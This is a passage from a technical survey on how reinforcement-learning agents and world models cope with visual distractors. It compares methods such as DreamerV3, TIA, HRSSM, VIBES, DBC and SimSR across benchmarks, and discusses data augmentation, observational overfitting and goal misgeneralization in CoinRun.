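Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, tested backgrounds that are complex but perfectly predictable. Each was one of 2,500 grids of random colours, determined by the elapsed time and the agent's last action. On the cheetah task, DreamerV3's return fell from 521 on the original background to 158, averaged over 3 seeds. The return of DrQ-v2, which has no world model, fell only from 736 to 565. DreamerV3's decoder reproduced the grids very well but blurred the cheetah or left it out. *MuDreamer* (2024) reports the same failure with real videos.

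Removing the decoder alone does not solve the problem. DreamerPro, a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, fell from 908 to 40 in the same test. *Contrastive World Models* compared Dreamer with a version that predicts its own future output and a contrastive version that works on patches of future images. On three tasks with video backgrounds, using three seeds, Dreamer and the self-predictive version made little progress, while the contrastive version did much better. The self-predictive version failed even when the distractors were simple moving balls, perhaps because encoding their motion was an easy way to make its output predictable.

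### Splitting the latent state

One response is to keep reconstruction but give the distractors a separate place. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, train two world models side by side, one for the task and one for the distractors. Each draws its own version of the image, and a learned mask M combines them:

image = M × (task model's image) + (1 − M) × (distractor model's image)

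The task model also predicts the reward. A second reward predictor takes the distractor model's latent state as input, and the distractor model is trained to make that predictor fail, much as DARL's encoder is trained against a background classifier. With only these objectives, the task model could reconstruct the whole image while the distractor model encoded nothing, so the distractor model is also trained to reconstruct the whole image by itself. The policy takes only the task model's latent state as input.

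This method, TIA, beat Dreamer and DBC on DeepMind Control tasks with video backgrounds, and it also worked with new videos of a similar kind. It did poorly on natural videos after training on random noise. The weights of the extra losses need tuning for each DeepMind Control task. If early rewards are rare and noisy, the distractor model can end up modeling the whole image, including the robot. Fu and colleagues assume that the task and the distractors evolve independently, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong.

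In *Denoised MDPs* (2022), Wang, Du and colleagues sort information more finely, by whether the agent can control it and whether it is related to the reward. They keep only what meets both conditions. In a simulated desk environment, their method identified all the noise factors, while TIA removed none. But Sun, Zang and colleagues object in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) that the method tends to overlook things that affect the reward but that the agent can't control.

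Both splits depend on the distractors having the expected form. When Hutson and colleagues put ordinary videos behind the cheetah, TIA scored 549 and Denoised MDP 397, compared with 244 for DreamerV3. With the predictable grids, TIA scored 200 and Denoised MDP 7. The grids respond to the agent's actions, so a model cannot identify them as distractors by checking whether they are independent of those actions. Hutson and colleagues instead weight each object's reconstruction error by how strongly the policy's action depends on that object's pixels. They also add an adversarial loss that removes information about the last action from the encoder's output. Together, these changes raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 383.

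### HRSSM: masking and a bisimulation loss

Sun and colleagues report that merely deleting the pixel decoder from Dreamer works poorly, so their method, HRSSM, removes the decoder and adds two losses. The first hides random blocks of the image sequence and trains the encoder to produce the same latent state as a slowly updated copy of itself that sees the full images. The second is a bisimulation loss that uses cosine distance, as SimSR does. Each loss is meant to compensate for the other's weakness, since random masks may hide something important and bisimulation targets are unreliable when the transition model is inaccurate.

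The ablations, with 3 seeds on tasks with video backgrounds, suggest that masking improves performance more than the bisimulation loss does. With only the bisimulation loss, the agent usually performed worst and never learned an acceptable policy for reacher. With only masking, it matched the full method on nearly half the tasks. HRSSM did slightly worse than two other methods on cartpole, perhaps because the masks sometimes hid the thin pole.

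### VIBES: comparing two predictors

Freed and colleagues aim for a bisimulation relation without computing distances. Their method, VIBES, starts from the same kind of bound as Dreamer but lets each image depend directly on earlier images. The unknown probability of the image then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound and cancels, so no decoder is needed. What remains to be maximised is

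Σ_t [ ln p(r_t|z_t,a_t) + ln p(z_t|z_{t−1},a_{t−1}) − ln p_adv(z_t|history) ]

The first term encourages latent states from which the model can predict the reward. The other two terms compare predictions of the same latent state. The dynamics model receives only the previous latent state and action, while the adversary receives the whole history of images, actions and latent states. If the adversary predicts better, the history contains information that the previous latent state lacks.

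In cartpole, for example, an encoder might represent only the direct causes of the reward and leave out the velocity, which the adversary can infer from earlier images. If two next latent states are equally likely when the velocity is unknown, the dynamics model gives the correct one a probability of ½ and the adversary gives it 1. The difference in log probability is ln ½ ≈ −0.69, and the encoder can remove this penalty by representing the velocity. The adversary therefore makes the encoder keep information, unlike the one in DARL, which makes it discard information.

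Training alternates between the world model and the adversary. While the world model trains, the adversary's parameters stay fixed, but gradients still pass through its inputs and targets to the encoder. The adversary learns three times as fast as the encoder so that it stays close to its optimum. On the cheetah task, the adversary's advantage over the dynamics model shrank about 15-fold during training but never disappeared.

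### What the theorems prove

Freed and colleagues work with histories instead of single images, because one image may not show everything that matters. They call a latent state sufficient if knowing the history as well would not improve the prediction of the reward or the next latent state. If an encoder's latent states are sufficient, grouping histories by the encoder's output gives a bisimulation relation. They also prove that if exact sufficiency is possible, every global optimum of the objective achieves it. This result requires an optimal adversary and data that cover all histories and actions.

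The encoder they use cannot reach exact sufficiency, because it adds Gaussian noise to its output. Any latent value could then come from any history, however improbably, so exact sufficiency would require every history to give the same reward. A further theorem does cover this encoder. It splits the objective into

C − Δ − M

where C is a constant, Δ is the information about the reward and the next latent state that the encoder has lost, and M is the error of the dynamics and reward models. Maximising the objective therefore reduces the lost information as far as the networks allow. Freed and colleagues do not turn Δ into a bound on the loss of return.

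None of these results says that the encoder discards distractors. The table compares four encoders for the two-place robot, leaving aside the added noise.

| Encoder's output | Reward prediction | Adversary's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Place | exact | none |
| Place and wall colour | exact | none, since both predictors know the colour |
| Place and camera grain | exact | none, since neither can predict the grain |
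| The same vector for every image | poor | none |

The first three encoders get the same score, so the objective does not favour dropping the colour or the grain. The fourth scores lower only because it cannot predict the reward, and it would score as well as the others if the agent had never seen a reward.

The pressure to discard distractors comes from the latent state's limited capacity. The encoder outputs 50 numbers whose mean vector has length 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, this vector can carry at most

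25 log₂(1 + 1/(50 × 0.01²)) ≈ 191 bits

An 84 by 84 colour image takes up about 169,000 bits. Anything the encoder stores about the background leaves less precision for representing the robot, which makes rewards harder to predict. But an encoder could still keep a small distractor with little loss of precision, since identifying one of 88 backgrounds takes only 6.5 bits. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not formalise this pressure to discard the background, so the evidence that VIBES removes distractors comes from experiments.

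### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

Freed and colleagues tested agents on six tasks at the benchmark's easy level, with background, colour and camera changes at once. The agents trained with four background videos and were tested with four others. The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps with five seeds.

| Method | All six tasks | Ball in cup | Reacher | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
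| VIBES | 701 | 844 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 593 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES with reconstruction instead | 417 | 144 | 360 | 639 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 591 | 598 | 611 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 103 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 99 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest average, and its lead over HRSSM is statistically significant, but more than half of that lead comes from reacher, the only task on which the two differ significantly. On walker, two contrastive methods did significantly better than VIBES, according to results taken from earlier work.

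The ablations help separate the effects of the limited latent state and the objective. The version with reconstruction has the same limit but scores 284 points less, so limited capacity does not help much if the objective makes the model encode the background. The version without the adversary learns by predicting rewards and its own next output, and it already matches HRSSM. This is surprising because the self-predictive model in *Contrastive World Models* did so badly. The limited latent state may explain the difference, but the two studies also use different architectures and backgrounds.

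The adversary adds another 95 points on average. In a deterministic simulator whose images show the full task state, the adversary should make no difference, because the best possible prediction from the history is equally accurate for every encoder. Freed and colleagues suggest that it helps when distractors or low resolution obscure the robot.

Only VIBES and its version without the adversary solved reacher. Freed and colleagues attribute this to the randomly placed target, which a model needs in order to predict the reward but which methods that focus on what the agent controls tend to neglect. This explanation is incomplete, because DreamerV3 also predicts rewards but scored 332. The target covers few pixels, so training DreamerV3 to reconstruct images may have left it little capacity to represent the target.

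Freed and colleagues examined the representation by finding the nearest neighbours of 20 latent states. The neighbours had different backgrounds but the same arm pose relative to the target, sometimes with the arm and target rotated together. These rotated states look different in the camera image but have the same best actions, and the encoder had placed them close together.

VIBES also works without images. Over 4 runs on a simulated snake robot with 100 links, observed through 401 numbers, it learned faster and earned higher returns than DreamerV3 and the version with reconstruction.

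### Robot manipulation, where a larger model does as well

The advantage over DreamerV3 disappeared on two manipulation tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap. In each episode, the robot appeared in front of one of 88 photographed indoor scenes, which stayed still throughout. Freed and colleagues used 6 seeds and two sizes of DreamerV3. The HRSSM scores come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Learned parameters | Lift cube | Turn tap | Neighbours with the same background |
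|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 8% and 6% |
| VIBES without the adversary | 1.4 million | 509 | 365 | not measured |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 41% on both |
| DreamerV3, smaller | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | not measured |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 | not measured |

The larger DreamerV3 had a higher average than VIBES on both tasks, although neither difference is statistically significant. It also had about 203,000 interactions with the environment, compared with 100,000 for VIBES. The adversary accounts for 1.9 million of VIBES's parameters and is used only during training, so the finished agent has 1.4 million, less than a seventh of DreamerV3's total. The adversary made learning more reliable, because without it two of the six runs never learned to turn the tap.

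The last column gives the share of a frame's five nearest neighbours, all from other episodes, that show the same scene. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1%. Each test used 50 episodes, and if their scenes were drawn independently, only about 43% of frames had a same-scene match in another episode. DreamerV3's score of 41% therefore means that its nearest neighbours showed the same scene in almost every case where a match existed. VIBES matched scenes far less often, but it had not removed the background completely.

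DreamerV3 could still control the robot because latent states organised by scene can also contain the gripper's position, which the actor can learn to use. Nearest neighbours show only which information dominates the distances between states. The test was also in-distribution, and DreamerV3 had seen each scene in about 23 episodes, so it could succeed by learning what to do in front of each one.

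### Can a larger model make up for distractors?

The larger of the two DreamerV3 models scored eight times as much as the smaller one on the tap task, which suggests that increasing model size can help, at least on familiar backgrounds. But without a test on plain backgrounds, it is unclear whether the extra parameters stored the scenes or helped with the task itself.

To test the effect of model size, Fu and colleagues trained the original Dreamer on the cheetah task at half, normal and double size. On a plain background, size made little difference. With distracting videos, returns were much lower but rose with each increase in size, though even the double-sized model scored well below the half-sized one on a plain background. The task was the same in both cases, so the extra capacity must have helped by modeling the background.

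Size does not explain all the differences between studies. Sun and colleagues' unofficial version of DreamerV3, with 18.2 million parameters, scored only 138 on the tap task. The official version scored 851 with fewer parameters, so the implementation and the amount of experience may matter more than size. The larger DreamerV3, with a nominal 12 million parameters, still scored only 277 on the Distracting Control Suite, where the backgrounds moved and were new at test time. Freed and colleagues did not vary these two conditions separately.

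More recent evidence on the effect of model size is limited and mostly indirect. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), a larger DreamerV3 did better on a walker task but worse on a four-legged robot task, and neither task had added distractors. The closest systematic test is on language models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that their robustness to irrelevant text grew with size but hardly improved between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

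Other recent studies show that the problem persists in current world models, though they don't isolate the effect of size. *StarWM* (2026) measured how well a classifier could predict an object's properties from DreamerV3's latent state. The classifier was perfect for a fixed object on an empty background, but its accuracy fell with each increase in distractor complexity. On a block-pushing task, *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that planning still worked with a few added squares but deteriorated quickly as more were added.

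*World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) also trained each model at the distractor level on which it was tested. A model that selects task-relevant information before predicting the future still beat all the others, so training on the same distractors did not make selection unnecessary. *TaskSense* (2026) likewise filters for relevance before encoding but keeps reconstruction. Byrd and colleagues avoid reconstruction and plan using only the controllable part of the latent state.

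None of these comparisons shows what happens at much larger scale. Freed and colleagues left out Dreamer 4 because it addresses a different problem. It learns from recorded human demonstrations and keeps information for many tasks. Such a model needs far more data and parameters but, unlike VIBES, does not have to relearn its representation whenever the reward changes.

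## Controlled comparisons with simpler methods

Most of the scores reported so far come from papers that introduced a new method, each with its own choice of tasks, backgrounds and competing methods. A few studies have run many methods under the same conditions, including general-purpose agents with no special protection against distractors. Their results are less favourable to the specialised methods.

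### What the benchmarks vary

In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) vary object colours, camera position and background videos, separately or together, in six DeepMind Control tasks without changing the physics. Each distractor can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly within it. A number between 0 and 1 sets how far the colours and camera may depart from the original, and adding more videos makes the background harder. The easy level uses 0.1 for colour and camera and four videos, and the medium level uses 0.2 and eight videos.

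The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps with five seeds, for distractors that change within the episode. QT-Opt has a critic but no actor, and searches for the action with the highest estimated value.

| Method | No distractors | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 98 | 86 |
| SAC with random crops | 836 | 270 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with random crops | 820 | 343 | 103 |

At the medium level, the best agents scored only slightly higher than an agent whose camera faced away from the robot. Distractors also do more harm together than expected from their separate effects. At the easy level, SAC with random crops kept 72% of its original return with only the moving camera, 80% with only the colour changes and 75% with only the videos. Multiplying these percentages gives 43%, but the agent kept only 32% with all three distractors at once.

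In the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, as Luo and colleagues describe it, the agent trains in front of a fixed, clean background and is then tested on random colours and video backgrounds. Because the background never varies in training, the data contain no evidence that it is irrelevant. The agent has to learn this another way, usually through artificial changes to the training images. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) is a newer benchmark that tests visual generalization along known axes.

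Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, in *DMC-VB*, remove exploration from the test by supplying recorded data. Their datasets cover three walking or running robots and a four-legged robot that must reach a goal in seven mazes. Each dataset holds a million steps, and the policies that produced them range from random to expert. For the walking and running robots, the images have either no distractors, static distractors or moving distractors. Every image comes with the true state of the simulator, so an experimenter can train one policy on images and another on states, and measure how much worse the image-based policy performs.

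### Why scores from different studies do not compare

The same algorithm can score very differently on the same task. On the walker's walking task with a clean background, plain SAC has a return of 228 after 500,000 steps in the tests by Stone and colleagues, and 786 after about 2 million steps in those by Luo and colleagues, which also used different networks. A new method that scored 500 could therefore look much better or much worse than SAC, depending on which result it was compared with.

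Copying a score from one study into another can also mix tests on unseen videos with tests on training videos. Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on unseen videos, but the score of 270 they list for SAC with random crops matches the figure in the table above, and the easy level of that benchmark specifies only one set of four videos. If SAC was tested on the same videos it was trained on, the comparison understates the advantage of VIBES.

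### A baseline that predicts rewards and its own next output

Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, asked which parts of the more elaborate methods are necessary. Their baseline adds two networks to SAC, one that predicts the reward and one that predicts the encoder's next output. It uses no metric, augmentation, contrastive loss or reconstruction. They tested it on six DeepMind Control tasks with natural videos in the background, with five runs each.

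Without reward prediction, the encoder collapsed towards a constant output, even though it was still trained with the critic's loss. Tomar and colleagues explain that early in training, the critic's estimates are too noisy to guide the encoder when distractors are present. Removing self-prediction instead reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, with the largest drop on cartpole.

Performance also fell significantly when the reward predictor was a linear function of the representation instead of a small network. A walking robot's reward may depend only on the movement of its centre of mass, and a linear predictor pushes the encoder to output little else. But the agent also needs the joint angles and velocities to choose its actions. A small network can discard this extra information when predicting the reward, so the encoder can keep it.

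The baseline scored higher than DBC, whose architecture is nearly the same apart from the metric loss. This suggests the metric did not help, although the DBC scores came from its original paper, not a rerun. Replacing self-prediction with a contrastive loss lowered performance, and Dreamer did worse than the baseline on most tasks with distractors.

The baseline also has limits. When rewards are rare, predicting them gives the encoder as little information as a bisimulation loss would. On a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, reconstructing only the robot on a black background was enough for robust performance, but someone must first separate the robot from the background. On Atari games without distractors, adding the two predictions hardly improved the underlying agent's performance. Tomar and colleagues conclude that an average over a whole benchmark is not very informative,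 and that researchers should report results separately for dense and rare rewards, short and long tasks, and images with and without distractors.

### Seven methods under the same conditions

Luo and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison. They tested five methods that learn bisimulation-style distances, namely DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP, against two baselines. One baseline is plain SAC, and the other is DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC and so closely resembles the baseline of Tomar and colleagues. The 370 task configurations break down as follows:

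- 200 combine 20 tasks observed as lists of numbers with 10 settings of random noise, which appears as extra numbers in the list.
- 84 combine 14 image tasks with six backgrounds.
- 30 combine six of the numerical tasks with five noise levels, after a random matrix has mixed the state with the noise.
- 56 combine the 14 image tasks with four kinds of background that differ between training and testing.

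The experimenters ran each combination with 12 seeds for numerical observations and five for images. To focus on the metrics, they removed the exploration bonus and inverse model from DBC-normed and gave SimSR a single transition model.

The table shows in-distribution returns for four of the backgrounds, averaged over the 14 image tasks. In the last column, every background pixel receives new random noise at every step.

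| Method | Clean | Grey video | Coloured video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

DBC came last in every column, and its updates took twice as long as SAC's. Plain SAC lost only 21 points when a grey video replaced the clean background, although the background makes up between 93% and almost 100% of the pixels in these tasks. The earlier tests of learned distances mostly used grey video, so they were easier than they looked. With coloured video, SAC had the second-highest average of the seven methods.

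Pixel noise was the hardest background for most methods, which is surprising because it fits even the simplest model of distractors, the block MDP. Luo and colleagues leave open why it was so hard.

RAP had the highest average in three of the four columns, but its metric may not be the reason. The researchers who ran the comparison used the settings from RAP's published code, which give the angle between representations a weight of 0.000001. They remark that this almost disables metric learning. RAP also had a lower learning rate than the other methods and a representation twice as long.

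A single task can strongly affect these averages. With coloured video, RAP scored 960 on reacher, where no other method exceeded 262. When steering a point mass to a target, SAC scored 888 and RAP 29. Without reacher, RAP's average with coloured video falls to 592 and SAC's rises to 674. Many of the confidence intervals span hundreds of points, so small differences in the table mean little. DBC's last place is still clear, since it also came last on the numerical tasks.

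### How much normalisation explains

On the numerical tasks, SimSR was clearly the best method. It scales every representation to length 1. Of the other encoders, only DBC-normed had any normalisation in these tests, in the form of a cap on length. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation to the output of every encoder. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the entries of each representation to a fixed mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The table shows returns before and after this change, with 32 noise numbers of standard deviation 8 in the observation.

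| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, hard turn | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |
| Walker, run | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
| Hopper, hop | 0 → 12 | 31 → 195 | 0 → 6 | 234 → 207 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR, even though it doesn't compute distances between pairs of states. Normalisation made little difference to SimSR because its representations already had a fixed length. SimSR did much worse when the self-prediction loss no longer trained its encoder. Much of SimSR's success on these tasks therefore comes from normalisation and self-prediction, which the improved DeepMDP also uses.

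The image encoders had layer normalisation from the start, and removing it substantially reduced performance for all methods. Earlier image experiments also used layer normalisation but did not test its contribution, so some of the improvement attributed to a particular loss may have come from the normalisation.

### The denoising factor

A return does not show whether the encoder removed the distractors or the policy learned to work around them. Luo and colleagues measure the encoder directly. For each image from the agent's experience, they produce other images with the same task state and newly drawn distractors. The positive score, Pos, is the average distance between the representations of such a pair. The negative score, Neg, is the average distance between the representations of two images drawn independently from the agent's experience. The denoising factor is

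DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

It lies between −1 and 1. A perfect encoder scores 1, because changing the distractors doesn't move its output at all.

Suppose the two-place robot is equally likely to be at either place, facing a wall that is equally likely to be red or blue. Its encoder puts the places 3 apart and the colours 1 apart, and the two distances add up. Redrawing the colour changes it half the time and moves the encoding by 1 when it does, so Pos averages 0.5. Two independent images differ in place half the time and in colour half the time, so Neg is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The denoising factor is therefore (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6. If the colours were 3 apart and the places 1 apart, it would be (2 − 1.5)/(2 + 1.5) ≈ 0.14.

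A high score does not guarantee a useful encoder. In cartpole, an encoder that output only the cart's position would score 1, because distractors would never affect its output, but the agent could not balance the pole. The factor therefore has to be read alongside the return. Computing it also requires a simulator that can draw the same state with different distractors, and the result depends on the policy, which determines which states appear in the images.

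### Training an encoder on the metric loss alone

Luo and colleagues separated the metric loss from the other losses that train the encoder. They let a SAC agent with its own encoder collect the data, then trained a second encoder on the same data with the metric loss alone. The agent never used this second encoder, so every method received data from the same kind of policy. The main results come from six numerical tasks with added noise.

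The metric losses removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction made little difference. Layer normalisation greatly increased the denoising factor of encoders trained by self-prediction, but only modestly increased that of encoders trained on a metric loss. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. MICo's denoising factor stayed low, as expected from its positive self-distances.

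These results concern the approximations that agents can compute, so they do not contradict the theorem about the exact bisimulation metric. In practice, though, self-prediction with normalisation takes less computation than these approximations and removed at least as much noise. DeepMDP's updates on images took 1.44 times as long as SAC's, while RAP's took 2.20 times as long.

### Unseen backgrounds

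In the out-of-distribution tests, SAC and DeepMDP again performed about as well as the metric-learning methods. Performance dropped only slightly on unseen grey videos, even for plain SAC, but much more on unseen coloured videos. With grey or coloured still images, all seven methods generalized poorly.

The set-up helps explain the failure on still images. In each still-image run, the agent trained in front of one unchanging picture, so it had no evidence about which pixels may vary. The video agents saw about 1,000 frames from four or five clips. Stone and colleagues found a related effect when they increased the number of training videos. Returns on unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off, while returns on the training videos fell because the agent had more backgrounds to cope with.

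Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied continuous control, mainly locomotion, with SAC as the only underlying algorithm. Most of their settings came from the original papers and had been tuned on images with clean or grey backgrounds. A method might do better on coloured video or numerical noise with settings tuned for those conditions.

### Data augmentation as invariance specified by hand

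With augmentation, the designer chooses which image changes should not matter, instead of leaving the agent to learn this. These changes are applied at random to the training images, while the action and reward stay the same. A random crop or shift moves the picture by a few pixels, colour changes alter the hue or brightness, and a random overlay blends the picture with an unrelated photograph. If the wall behind the two-place robot is recoloured at random, the critic is trained on images of R in front of green, yellow and purple walls, always with the same reward. These images provide evidence that wall colour is irrelevant, which two real wall colours could not provide.

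A poorly chosen augmentation can also remove information the agent needs. Mirroring the robot's image swaps left and right, so an encoder that ignored mirroring could not distinguish a position on the left from its mirror image on the right. Random colour changes would be just as harmful to a driving agent that has to recognise a red light.

Strong augmentation can make the critic unstable. The critic learns from a target that contains its own estimate for the next image, and if an overlay distorts that image, errors enter the target and spread to later estimates. A method called SVEA keeps strong augmentation out of the target:

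y = r + γ Q(x',a')

J = α (Q(x,a) − y)² + β (Q(τ(x),a) − y)²

Here τ(x) is a strongly augmented copy of the image x, and α and β are weights. A slowly updated copy of the critic computes the target y from the next image x', which is not strongly augmented. The critic therefore learns to give the same value to both versions of the current image, while the target stays steady. The actor trains only on images without strong augmentation.

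Augmentation protects mainly against the kind of change it imitates. Stone and colleagues trained agents with random crops on clean images and then added distractors. The best agents kept at least half of their return until colour changes reached 0.6 on the difficulty scale. But they had already lost half when an unfamiliar background, blended with the original, made up less than a tenth of the mix. Cropping had taught them to tolerate small shifts of the image, which have little in common with new backgrounds.

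Tomar and colleagues suspect that even the success of random crops in training with distractors depends on how the benchmark frames its images. The robot is always in the centre, so a crop cuts away background and never the robot. They moved the robot to the side or zoomed out, and measured the normalised score on the cheetah and walker tasks:

| Augmentation | Standard view | Robot off-centre | Zoomed out |
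|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Random flip | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

They describe the decline for crops as drastic, but the uncertainty on the first figure is 0.14, so the numbers are only weak evidence for the explanation. However, crops did lose their lead over flips once the view changed.

### Recent results with clean training images

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent broad comparison. It trains all agents on clean images, then tests them without further training under seven kinds of visual change, on six DeepMind Control tasks and four Robosuite manipulation tasks. The table gives average returns.

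| Method | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, small random shifts only | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | 663 | 45 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 54 |
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |

SRM masks out random frequencies in the training images so that the agent cannot rely on any one scale of texture. It came second on both benchmarks, ahead of every world model except VIGOR. HRSSM, which also uses masks, was only slightly better than DreamerV3 on the control tasks and worse on manipulation. However, HRSSM was built to learn to ignore distractors that are present in training, and this training had none.

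An advantage on one benchmark can transfer poorly to another. For example, SimGRL beat DrQ-v2 by 84 points on the control tasks but did no better on Robosuite, where all the scores were low.

VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, a world model without reconstruction that plans by predicting several steps ahead. An unfamiliar background changes the first representation, and each further prediction can increase the error. Park and colleagues counter this by shifting all the training images slightly and adding an overlay to half of them. Starting from either kind of image, the model has to predict the representations of the following images as they look without an overlay. With d for the dynamics model, ẑ for the predicted representation and z^w for the encoding of a slightly shifted image, the loss at each step is

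‖d(ẑ_t, a_t) − z^w_{t+1}‖²

An additional loss keeps the encodings of the same image with and without the overlay close together.

Applying the strong augmentation to every image instead reduced the score on the control tasks to 48% of VIGOR's, so how the agent uses augmented images matters as much as having them. VIGOR also generalized well when other families of augmentation replaced the overlays, and the same approach improved DreamerV3. Park and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from consistency in the latent space rather than from the particular augmentation. But every version relied on someone choosing augmentations that leave the task intact.

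### Fixed datasets and pretrained encoders

Ortiz and colleagues tested DINO, a general-purpose image encoder already trained on images from outside the task, and three encoders pretrained on their own recordings, one each by a one-step inverse model, self-prediction and reconstruction. They then froze each encoder and trained a policy on its output to imitate the recorded actions. For the simplest comparison, they trained an encoder and policy together on the same imitation task, without pretraining.

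The simplest method, training the encoder by imitation alone, outperformed the pretrained encoders overall. The datasets were large, so imitation gave the encoder a lot of information about what the task requires. Every image-based method still performed much worse than a policy trained on the true states.

When expert recordings were scarce, pretraining an encoder on a large set of mixed-quality recordings did lead to better policies than using the expert recordings alone. Pretraining on recordings of a robot heading for random, invisible goals had the same benefit for learning a new task from few examples.

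The methods might do better under other conditions. The inverse model looked only one step ahead, and such models can give different states the same representation. DINO expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64 by 64 images to that size, so the picture filled only about 8% of the input. Freezing the encoders also prevented them from adapting to the task. The results are therefore evidence against using a pretrained encoder unchanged, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning one.

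### Causal and adversarial methods have not had an equal test

None of these comparisons includes MISA, invariant risk minimization, DARL or WAPPO. It is unknown whether causal selection or adversarial training against a background classifier beats normalised self-prediction or a well-chosen augmentation. The closest evidence comes from papers that proposed a competing method. DARL ranked barely above plain PPO in the ProcGen tests by Lee and colleagues, and MISA did worse than the unmodified algorithm in the goal-reaching tests by Han and colleagues.

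The existing benchmarks would also need changes for these methods. MISA and DARL require several labelled training environments, which a clean-training benchmark does not provide. The Distracting Control Suite could supply them if each background video counted as one environment. The baselines would then have to train on the same videos, pooled, because otherwise a gain from seeing more backgrounds could look like a gain from the adversarial loss. All methods would also need the same normalisation and augmentation, because either can change a return by more than the choice of loss.

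## Assumptions shared by all the methods, and how they fail

Some failures come from the training data, the camera or the task. Changing the objective does not fix them, because the images and rewards lack information that the encoder needs.

### Features that never vary apart from the task

Suppose a lamp in the two-place robot's house is on whenever the robot is at R and off whenever it is at L. On the training images, an encoder that encodes only the lamp carries the same information as one that encodes only the place, so any objective computed from these images gives the two encoders the same loss. Invariant causal prediction returns an empty set in this case, which at least reveals the ambiguity. If the bulb later fails, the lamp encoder outputs L everywhere. The robot then switches places at every step, and its return from R falls from 10 to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3.

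Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a real case in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, which rewards the agent for moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which change as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain was only about 10%, perhaps because other cues remained. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and textures, which move backwards on the screen as the character moves forwards.

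Song and colleagues also analyse a linear version of the problem. The agent observes two sets of numbers computed from the task state, the first by the same function in every level and the second by a function that changes from level to level. An agent trained on a single level can solve the task using either set or any weighted mixture of the two. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent leaves some weight on the second set, so the policy does worse on new levels.

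Which solution an agent learns then depends on its network as well as its data. In the linear experiments, adding layers reduced how much performance dropped on new levels, although the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new. Most of the networks trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, a ProcGen game, reached the maximum training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from about 3 to 6.5.

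The same ambiguity can make an agent ignore the object it should seek. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended reward.

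Success rates can hide an agent's failure to pursue the coin, because the agent may touch it in passing. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Across 950 images, its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to stay at the wall, where the critic had learned to assign high value.

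These agents used ordinary PPO, but methods that discard distractors could make the problem worse. If the end wall always predicts the reward, an encoder can discard the coin and still predict every reward and transition just as accurately. Limited capacity would even favour dropping the coin.

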